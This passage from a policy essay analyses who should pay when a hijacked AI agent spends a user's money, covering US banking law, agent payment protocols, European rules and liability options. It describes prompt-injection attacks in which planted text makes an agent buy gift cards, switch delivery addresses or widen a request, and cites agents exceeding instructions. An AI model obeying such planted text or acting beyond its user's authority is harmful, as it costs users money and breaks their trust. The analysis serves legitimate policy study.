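Neither comparison settles the question, because the robbery rule concerns force at a cash machine and the brother makes a decision that software can't legally make. But the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, which should help Ana when the facts are unclear. Her case is much stronger if the thief stole her login from the vendor and used it himself, because he is then plainly a separate person and she never furnished him with anything. Citi's clause on leaked logins is therefore the hardest part of its new terms to defend.

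No court seems to have decided any of this for an AI agent. Lawyers expect the disputes to test the limits of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

#### Can the bank's terms remove the protection?

The statute behind Regulation E invalidates any agreement in which a consumer waives the rights it gives her. Citi's definition of "authorised" therefore can't change the status of a transfer that the law counts as unauthorised, and it adds little when the law already counts the transfer as authorised.

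Citi's lawyers appear to have allowed for this. The sentence on agents that exceed their authority ends with "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but the sentence on leaked logins has no such exception.

The agreement also disclaims any "obligation to investigate the authority or validity" of what an agent does. Under Regulation E, a bank that receives a proper report of an unauthorised transfer must investigate it, generally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, and a contract can't remove that duty either. But reading in the agreement that she authorised everything may discourage a customer from complaining.

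Regulation E doesn't protect business customers. Citi's agreement makes them responsible for unauthorised access by third parties using their login, and all customers acknowledge that the bank's security procedures are "commercially reasonable". That phrase comes from Article 4A, but a court can still find that the procedures weren't commercially reasonable, as one did in the Maine builder's case.

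#### The vendor as a financial institution

Regulation E might also apply to the vendor. Its definition of "financial institution" includes a company that holds no deposits but issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. Some payment apps fall under that definition. If Ana signs in to her agent with a password from the vendor, and the vendor has agreed to send money from her bank account, the vendor arguably does too. It would then have to investigate a disputed transfer and refund her if the transfer was unauthorised.

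This would suit Ana, but the vendor would argue that it supplies general-purpose software that happens to work on banking websites. That argument is more convincing for a browser agent than for an agent advertised as a way to pay bills.

#### If she pays by card

In the original case, Ana's agent buys gift cards with a stored payment card. If the card is a debit card, the same questions arise under Regulation E. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has no "furnished" exception. Under Regulation Z, a charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

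Ana could still lose on grounds of apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man let a business associate charge up to $500 on his card, and the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the federal limit on liability didn't apply because the cardholder had voluntarily handed over the card. Ana could argue that her case differs because a stranger, not the assistant she chose, decided what to buy.

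PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. A credit cardholder can also dispute goods that didn't arrive as agreed. That would help if the agent had bought headphones that never came, but the gift card shop delivered what it sold.

### What regulators have done so far

In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were looking at whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for what their agents do. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining the same question.

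California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, which Governor Gavin Newsom launched in July, is an obvious place for such work. Its head, Rohit Chopra, used to run the CFPB. Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) describes his August announcement that the agency would investigate whether businesses use AI in ways that undermine existing consumer protections. But the state may have trouble forcing Citi or Wells Fargo to change, because federal agencies supervise national banks and federal law overrides some state rules for them.

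An enforcement attorney from New York went further at a banking conference, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. The remark is not a rule. It conflicts less than it might seem with the regulators' private support for the October blocks, because a regulator can want banks to keep unvetted agents out and still object when banks make customers pay for the ones that get in.

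### How the payment schemes record what the user approved

The conference panel noted that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. New terms don't solve this problem. Google and the card networks have designed systems to give banks a record of the authorisation.

#### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as an open standard in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", which are digital records signed with a cryptographic key. The signature shows which key was used and that nobody has altered the record since.

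If Ana is present for the purchase, the original version works roughly like this:

1. She asks her agent for headphones under $200, and it finds a pair.
2. The shop sends a cart listing the product, price and delivery details, and signs it to commit itself to that offer.
3. Her phone shows her the cart. She approves it with a fingerprint or similar check, and the phone signs it. The result is a Cart Mandate.
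4. The card network and her bank receive a separate Payment Mandate, which tells them that an agent took part and whether Ana was present.
5. The payment goes through, and the signed records remain available in case of a dispute.

If Ana won't be present for the purchase, she signs an Intent Mandate in advance. It sets out what the agent may buy, under what conditions and until when, and includes the agent's plain-language restatement of her request. The agent can then buy when an offer fits the mandate. A shop that is unsure whether its offer fits can ask Ana to confirm.

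#### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks base agent payments on tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only in specified circumstances. With Intelligent Commerce, which Visa announced in April 2025, Ana adds her card to the agent, the card issuer confirms her identity, and Visa supplies a token for that agent to use. She approves a purchase instruction with a passkey, a login key that her phone unlocks with her face or fingerprint. Visa can compare the agent's request with that instruction and any spending limit before the payment proceeds.

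Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops distinguish approved agents from other bots. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website. Each signature is tied to the site, the time and whether the agent is browsing or paying, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, also announced in April 2025, works similarly. Mastercard registers the agent and issues an "agentic token" linked to the agent and the user's consent. The shop and the issuer can then see that an agent made the purchase and which one.

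### Why a valid signature doesn't rule out a hijack

A signature proves that a key approved certain words and numbers, but it doesn't show why the agent proposed them. In the Grok theft, for example, the transfer had the valid signature that tokens need to leave a cryptocurrency wallet, yet it sent the money to a stranger.

How much the record helps Ana depends on when the planted text takes effect.

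| What the planted text does | What Ana signed | Do the signatures match the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent order $1,000 of gift cards | Headphones under $200 | No, so the payment should fail |
| Sends the agent to a dishonest seller of $199 headphones | Headphones under $200 | Yes |
| Makes the agent draft a broader request before she signs | "Headphones and gift cards up to $1,000" | Yes |
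| Changes the delivery address before she approves the cart | The cart with the thief's address | Yes |

In the first row, the mandate is a good defence, provided that ordinary code checks the order against it. If the payment goes through anyway, the signed limit is Ana's best evidence that she never authorised it. A mandate is considerably better than a card number stored in an agent, and it covers her case.

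The other rows resemble CaMeL's remaining weakness, in that planted text can still corrupt the data. The last two also depend on Ana reading what she signs. A signature on her phone is a better safeguard than a click inside the agent, because the agent can't sign for her, but people who approve 93 per cent of permission requests won't study every address. A bank that treats her signature as conclusive would make her responsible for text she never saw.

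Registration has a similar limit. It proves that the request came from Ana's usual agent, and a hijacked agent is still Ana's usual agent.

### Who pays when the user disputes the payment

AP2 supplies evidence but sets no liability rule, so the rules of the card network or other payment system still determine who bears the loss. Visa and Mastercard handle agent purchases through their dispute systems. The issuer refunds the cardholder and may then recover the money from the shop's side through a chargeback.

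When a cardholder reports fraud on an ordinary online purchase, the shop usually bears the loss if nobody authenticated the cardholder, and the issuer usually bears it if the shop used an approved method of authentication. Passkey approval may therefore shift more of the loss from shops to issuers, if the network accepts it as authentication for that purchase.

| Scheme | Record of approval | Who probably bears a disputed hijack |
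|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | Signed cart | Whoever the payment system's rules name; the user if they treat her signature as decisive |
| AP2, user absent | Signed conditions | The same, but the user has a strong case if the purchase broke the conditions |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Passkey-approved instruction and agent token | Shop or issuer if the charge counts as fraud; otherwise the user |
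| Mastercard Agent Pay | User's consent and agentic token | Shop or issuer if the charge counts as fraud; otherwise the user |

The agent vendor doesn't appear in the last column. Neither Visa nor Mastercard seems to have published a general rule that makes the vendor pay when its agent is hijacked. A network could add one fairly easily, because it already registers the agents and could make repayment a condition of registration. Without such a rule, an issuer that refunds Ana would have to rely on a contract with the vendor or sue it to recover the money.

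### Europe and Britain

European law is clearer about who pays first. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Under Article 72, a bank's record that the payment instrument was used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The same should apply to a signed mandate, although the directive doesn't mention AI agents.

The directive also requires a licence for companies that start payments from a customer's bank account. A bank can refuse a licensed company access only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, not just to protect its deposits. If a payment made through such a company was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first. If the company was responsible, it must then compensate the bank. The company has to prove that its part of the process worked properly.

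If Ana's agent used a licensed service of this kind, she could get her money back without first working out whose system had failed. An agent that logged in with her password would not be covered, and her bank might accuse her of gross negligence for sharing the password.

European rules also make a simple hijack harder. For most online transfers, the customer has to approve the payment with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval is valid only for that amount and recipient. Some payments, including small ones, can be exempt. If the bank doesn't require this check, the customer generally bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

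Britain kept most of these rules after leaving the EU, but its newer refund scheme for tricked customers could leave a gap. If a court decides that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, Ana gets a refund under the older rules. If it decides that the transfer was authorised because the agent was hers, she would need the newer scheme, and her bank could argue that the thief deceived her software rather than her.

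## Comparing the possible allocations

A lawmaker could settle a case like Ana's in advance by leaving the loss with her, making one of the companies pay whether or not it was careless, or relying on negligence law. Another option is to make the vendor refund her and let it recover part of the money from the developer. The invented figures in Ana's case give a rough estimate of what each choice would cost.

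### The rules on the same figures

If one party bears every loss, it takes its own precaution when that saves money, and the others have no reason to act. The total is then $16 for a strictly liable site, $11.20 for a developer and $7 for a vendor, as in the earlier precaution table. If Ana bears the loss, nobody acts and the total is $20, unless her vendor happens to offer a working spending limit.

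Suppose the vendor refunds Ana but can recover from the developer any losses that the developer's training would have prevented. The vendor's checks leave $4 of losses and training would halve that, so a developer that skipped training would owe $2. The developer therefore spends $1.20 on training. The vendor pays $3 for checks and $2 in refunds, for a total of $6.20. Negligence law gives the same total if courts set due care correctly, but users bear the remaining $2 of losses.

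Each of the last four columns changes one assumption. A vendor with no money also has no insurance, so the threat of liability doesn't affect it.

| Rule | Total | Part left with users | Companies make deals easily | Courts excuse the costliest lapse | Vendor has no money | One company is developer and vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
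| Site strictly liable | $16.00 | $0 | $6.20 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Developer strictly liable | $11.20 | $0 | $6.20 | $11.20 | $11.20 | $6.20 |
| Vendor strictly liable | $7.00 | $0 | $6.20 | $7.00 | $20.00 | $6.20 |
| Vendor pays, with recourse to developer | $6.20 | $0 | $6.20 | $7.00 | $11.20 or $20.00 | $6.20 |
| Negligence | $6.20 | $2.00 | $6.20 | $11.20 | $11.20 | $6.20 |

Deals between companies fix the problems with every rule except the one that leaves the loss with Ana, because under that rule no company gains by paying another to prevent the loss. If the vendor is insolvent, the total under the recourse rule is $11.20 when Ana can claim directly from the developer and $20 when she can't.

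A negligence rule works well only if courts set the right standard of care. If they decide that vendors needn't check payments, the total cost rises to $11.20, and users bear $10 of it. Requiring too much care is a less expensive mistake here, since wrongly requiring the site to do vetting as well would bring the total to $7.60 at most.

These totals exclude the cost of disputes, which could easily change the ranking. With both precautions in place, about two users in 1,000 are still hijacked each year. If a simple refund claim costs almost nothing to handle, negligence loses its 80-cent advantage over strict vendor liability once arguing about fault costs $400 per hijack, which might be the price of an hour of a lawyer's time.

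### Leaving the loss with users

The main AI providers' terms, and some banks' new terms, leave the loss with the user. The arguments for this are that Ana chose the agent and agreed to the terms, that nobody has to investigate anything, and that volunteers can give agents away without fear of a lawsuit. But Ana can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one, so a vendor gains no customers by spending $3 on checks.

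A vendor could get around that by backing its promises with money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this built at Carnegie Mellon University. The vendor publishes a rule that software can check, such as a cap on each payment, and locks up a deposit on a blockchain, a shared record that the vendor can't alter. The agent's software logs its tool calls. A user who thinks the agent broke the rule posts a bond and files a claim. The vendor then has three days to supply the log to an independent verifier. If the agent broke the rule, or the log is missing or altered, the user gets a fixed payout, whether or not the vendor was careless.

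In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system caught 63.6 per cent of the runs in which an agent broke a rule, and 79.8 per cent when the researchers changed the agents to record approvals and other key facts in a structured form. The system also wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of clean runs. At that rate, a dishonest user whose agent ran 100 errands a year would have about seven chances to collect. However, a payment cap should be easier to check than many of the rules in the tests.

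The deposit is a bigger weakness. It needs to cover only one payout at the start, and if it runs out, later claims go unpaid until the vendor adds money. And a careless vendor doesn't have to make any promises.

### Making the site pay

Hardly anyone proposes strict liability for marketplaces, although British banks want online platforms to help pay for scams. Strict liability makes the most sense when a tool was malicious from the start, because the marketplace accepted the thief's listing and can remove it for everyone. But a free registry whose tools reach 10,000 users would expect to pay out $140,000 a year even after spending $20,000 on vetting. It would probably close or list only large companies' tools, and people would install tools from strangers' links instead.

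A site could instead be liable only if it ignored a report. A volunteer can delete a reported tool in minutes, and any dispute would mostly be about when the site received the report and when it acted. Someone else would still need to pay for losses that occurred before the first report.

### Making the developer pay

Making model developers bear the loss is attractive because there are few of them and the largest have plenty of money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models for over 80 per cent of deployments. A better defence at any of the three would protect many users, and a developer that had to pay for every hijack would have a strong reason to look for better defences.

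Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a cheapest-cost-avoider argument for placing more of the liability on developers, because they control the system's design, training data and safety protocols while users control very little. One of Haykel's main examples is OpenAI's Operator, the agent that bought the $31 eggs. OpenAI both trained the model and sold the agent. When one company trains the model and another sells the agent, the vendor controls much of the system's design, so the argument supports holding the vendor liable at least as strongly as it supports holding the model's developer liable.

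If only the developer bears the loss, vendors can skip payment checks, which is why the total is $11.20. A developer that hosts its model could require the checks by contract and cut off vendors that drop them. It can't do that with a downloadable model, so it might stop releasing such models, and small vendors would lose a cheap option. Exempting downloadable models would avoid this, but then the obvious party to charge is the vendor running the copy.

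American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI agents without new legislation. They already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but Weil and colleagues think most courts wouldn't extend that doctrine to agents. One leading test for such activities also requires a risk of physical harm. Shapira and colleagues mention scholars who want courts to take away profits that a company made unjustly at other people's expense. Ana would recover far less than she lost that way, because she pays her vendor only $240 a year.

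### Making the vendor pay

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. Their essay on Schneier on Security cites a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries themselves. A vendor that blames Ana for not watching her agent is using much the same defence.

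Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, asks who controlled how the agent did its job. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a customer sets the goal but lets the contractor choose the method, and generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Responsibility may then fall on the company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

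Yao would have courts put four questions to the agent's log:

1. Did a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Did the act fall within the agent's permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk line, such as an irreversible payment, without confirmation?

If the agent pursued the user's goal by an unauthorised method, the contractor comparison applies. If it pursued a different goal, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the job for his own purposes. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

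Gift cards have nothing to do with headphones, so Ana's case would count as a frolic. If the planted text had sent her agent to a dishonest headphone seller, the purchase would still have served her goal, and the contractor comparison would apply instead. It seems odd to treat two thefts by the same method so differently. The frolic comparison is also strained, since a hijacked agent is more like an employee who falls for a fake email from the boss while still doing his job. However, Yao usually has in mind the company that gave the agent its tools and permissions, which is normally the vendor, so both comparisons point to the same company.

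Under strict liability, a vendor can include the cost of refunds in its price, while Ana can't get a discount for bearing the loss herself. This makes strict liability less unfair than it can seem when the vendor did everything right. A start-up with no money is a harder problem, because it couldn't pay the refunds anyway and so may skip the checks.

### Refunding the user first

A refund-first law would make the vendor repay Ana promptly and let the companies argue afterwards. Haykel points to the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

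Dividing the losses by a fixed percentage is simple, but a 50:50 split gives the developer too little reason to train its model. With both precautions in place, dropping the payment checks would add $8 of losses, so the $3 checks are worthwhile for the vendor only if it bears at least 37.5 per cent of the losses. Dropping the training would add $2, so the $1.20 training is worthwhile for the developer only if it bears at least 60 per cent. If the vendor bears 39 per cent and the developer 61 per cent, both precautions are worthwhile and the total falls to $6.20.

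A fixed split leaves little room for error. If training cost $1.30 instead of $1.20, the two minimum shares would add up to more than 100 per cent and no split would work. No legislature knows these costs to the nearest ten cents, so recourse based on fault looks safer than a fixed split.

Fault-based recourse has practical problems of its own. Developers' standard terms may block it, in which case the law would have to override them. The vendor also has to show that the model was at fault. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompt on the model without the vendor's software around it, but they note that a planted instruction on a web page may have disappeared by then. The cost is less of a problem if the vendor combines its claims. Spending $200,000 to recover losses from 5,000 hijacks comes to $40 per hijack, or about 8 cents per user, which leaves most of the 80-cent gain. A $2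 million dispute would use it all up. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to persuade the developer to train its model, which would avoid the expense of a dispute.

Refunding users first also exposes the vendor to false claims. Few have been found so far under Britain's refund scheme, and a vendor with a complete log could check most claims within days. A small vendor might still struggle to pay thousands of refunds before it recovered any money.

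### Keeping negligence

Negligence law already exists, and it doesn't make a small company pay if the company took proper care. Its main disadvantage for Ana is that proving carelessness could cost more than she lost.

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would make this cheaper by giving courts a list of features to look for. An agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk acts, show how uncertain it is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs are missing, a court could presume that they would have hurt the case of the company that should have kept them. Haykel similarly suggests that if the victim shows that the agent departed from published best practice, the developer would have to prove that it had reasonable safeguards.

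Under either proposal, the parties could still dispute Ana's own conduct. Yao would reduce the award of a user who knowingly switched off the confirmations after a specific warning. Haykel counts five American jurisdictions where any fault by the victim defeats the claim, and ten states where half the fault does. If a vendor persuaded a jury that Ana was half to blame, it would owe her nothing in any of those 15 jurisdictions. Yao also concedes that identifying the responsible company doesn't help a victim if that company can't pay.

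### A safe harbour for secure agents

Some lawmakers would protect companies that meet a security standard from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would get a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Ana lost only money, so the bill would not affect her claim. Haykel worries that the certifiers would compete for clients by being lenient.

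If the standard required both payment checks and training, a full safe harbour would give a total of $6.20 and few disputes. If thieves then adapted so that the checks stopped only half of hijacks, the total would rise to $9.20, and users would bear $5 of it until somebody updated the standard. Trout and colleagues warn against blanket immunity in exchange for certification.

Some proposals offer narrower protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find a problem through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it, with exceptions for bad faith. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) caps a company's liability at a bond posted in advance, but only while its agent stays within an authorised range of behaviour. A $1,000 gift card order would presumably fall outside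 that range, so Ana could recover in full, but the cap would then not protect the vendor against the hijacks it most fears. It might be better to let certification reduce a vendor's fines but not the refunds it owes users.

#### Access in exchange for certification

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a different reward for vendors. They ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account. If a platform can refuse every agent, users and vendors invest too little in useful automation, because the platform can later shut them out or demand a share of the gains. If users can bring in any agent, vendors invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

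Their compromise, "certified delegation", gives access to any agent that meets a published standard. A platform can't refuse such an agent merely because it is software, but can block it on documented evidence of danger. The standard would include logs, a way for the user to withdraw permission, and procedures for dealing with planted instructions. It would be stricter for payments than for comparing products, and high-risk vendors might also need insurance or a bond. This would let careful agents into the American banks that now keep outside agents from moving money, without forcing those banks to accept every agent.

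Zhang and Xu say their model doesn't produce a unique liability rule, but they suggest holding whoever can best control each risk liable for it. The vendor would be liable for acts outside the user's authorisation, which covers Ana's gift cards. The platform would be liable for carelessness in its own security, and the certifier for grossly negligent reviews. A user would be liable for knowingly overriding a required warning. Their list leaves out the toolmaker and any separate model developer, so the vendor would need another legal basis to recover money from either.

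Certification could also keep small vendors out, as Zhang and Xu acknowledge. If an audit cost $150,000, it would come to 15 cents per user for a company with a million users and $150 per user for one with a thousand. Total refunds grow with the number of users, so they are easier on small vendors unless an attack hits many users at once. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) proposes ready-made security components that developers can add without being experts in planted instructions, which would help whichever rule applied.

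### Insurance and compensation funds

Strict vendor liability works worst when the vendor has no money, and compulsory insurance is the most direct remedy. Under one proposal in *The Agent Economy* (2026), an insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators require a minimum level of cover, with higher premiums for agents that act more independently in sensitive areas.

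This works only if insurers will sell the policies, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes traditional insurers as retreating from AI. Trout and colleagues expect businesses could buy billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate, though the lead author works for a company that sells such cover. They would base prices partly on current security tests, because AI changes too quickly for past claims to be a good guide. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also tries to estimate losses, using how an agent behaves and where its customers use it.

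A compensation fund would collect a levy from the industry and pay victims regardless of fault. According to Haykel, the American fund for vaccine injuries has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s. The same design could pay Ana quickly, but a flat levy would do little to prevent hijackings. With many vendors in the fund, one vendor's safety checks would barely change its own levy, so vendors would skip them.

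Voluntary membership makes this worse. Suppose half the vendors lose $2 per user and the other half lose $20. If they all have the same number of users, each would pay a levy of $11 per user. The safer vendors would save $9 per user by leaving, which would raise the levy for the rest to $20. A fund that charged riskier vendors more would avoid much of this, but someone would have to measure each vendor's risk.

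A fund could weaken incentives less if it paid only when the vendor and its insurer couldn't. Haykel suggests starting with a trial for financial agents that covers unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. Ana's loss would be a good test case.

### Whether liability would hold agents back

Companies often argue that liability will slow innovation and take useful products off the market. Schneier and Sanders are willing to lose some uses of agents, and reply that a company that won't stand behind its agent doesn't deserve customers. Losing those uses could hurt people who can't afford a human lawyer and would gladly risk using an AI one.

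The choice is easier for a shopping agent. Seven dollars is about 3 per cent of a year's subscription at $20 a month, which seems unlikely to drive a product that people want off the market. *The Agent Economy* objects that operators who bear full liability will control their agents tightly and limit what the agents can do, but some tightening is desirable for an agent with a payment card.

Unclear responsibility can slow adoption too. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI over worries about errors, and over 90 per cent wanted insurance for it. The figures suggest that some customers would welcome a company that took responsibility, though wanting insurance doesn't mean they would pay for it.

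Free agents are the hardest case because volunteer developers charge no subscription fee that they could raise by $7. If the law exempted volunteers, people who ran free agents themselves would bear their own losses, even though those agents may have the widest permissions. These users could still protect their money by setting a spending limit at their bank, if it offers one.

### Different hijacks and different losses

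Ana can't find out how the hostile text reached her agent, so her refund shouldn't depend on it, though the vendor's recourse against others can. If the tool was malicious from the start, the vendor could pursue a marketplace that had ignored a report about it. If an intruder altered an honest company's tool, the vendor could pursue that company for the lapse that let the intruder in. If a stranger planted the text in a product listing, often only the developer is left to pursue. The main reason to treat Ana differently would be that she had installed the tool after the vendor specifically warned her against it.

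The type of loss matters more, because a stolen payment has an obvious value but a leaked file doesn't, and payment checks can't stop the leak. On Ana's figures, making the vendor bear the whole loss is better than making the developer bear it only if the vendor's $3 of safeguards stop more than 59 per cent of hijacks. At 59 per cent, $8.20 of losses remain, and adding the safeguards brings the total to $11.20, the same as for the developer. If a vendor's safeguards against leaks are weaker than that, the developer should bear more of the loss. Haykel proposes fixed payments for different categories of harm, so Ana at least wouldn't have to prove what her private files were worth.

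Strict liability has a stronger justification when the harm falls on outsiders, because otherwise the price of the agent leaves out harm to people who never chose to use it. Suppose the planted text makes Ana's agent email a malicious file to a client, and the file wipes the client's records. The client never accepted the vendor's terms and gained nothing from the agent. Even the safe-harbour version that Haykel describes for contracting parties would leave the client free to sue. The damage could also exceed everything a small vendor owns, so compulsory insurance matters more for this kind of loss than for stolen gift cards.
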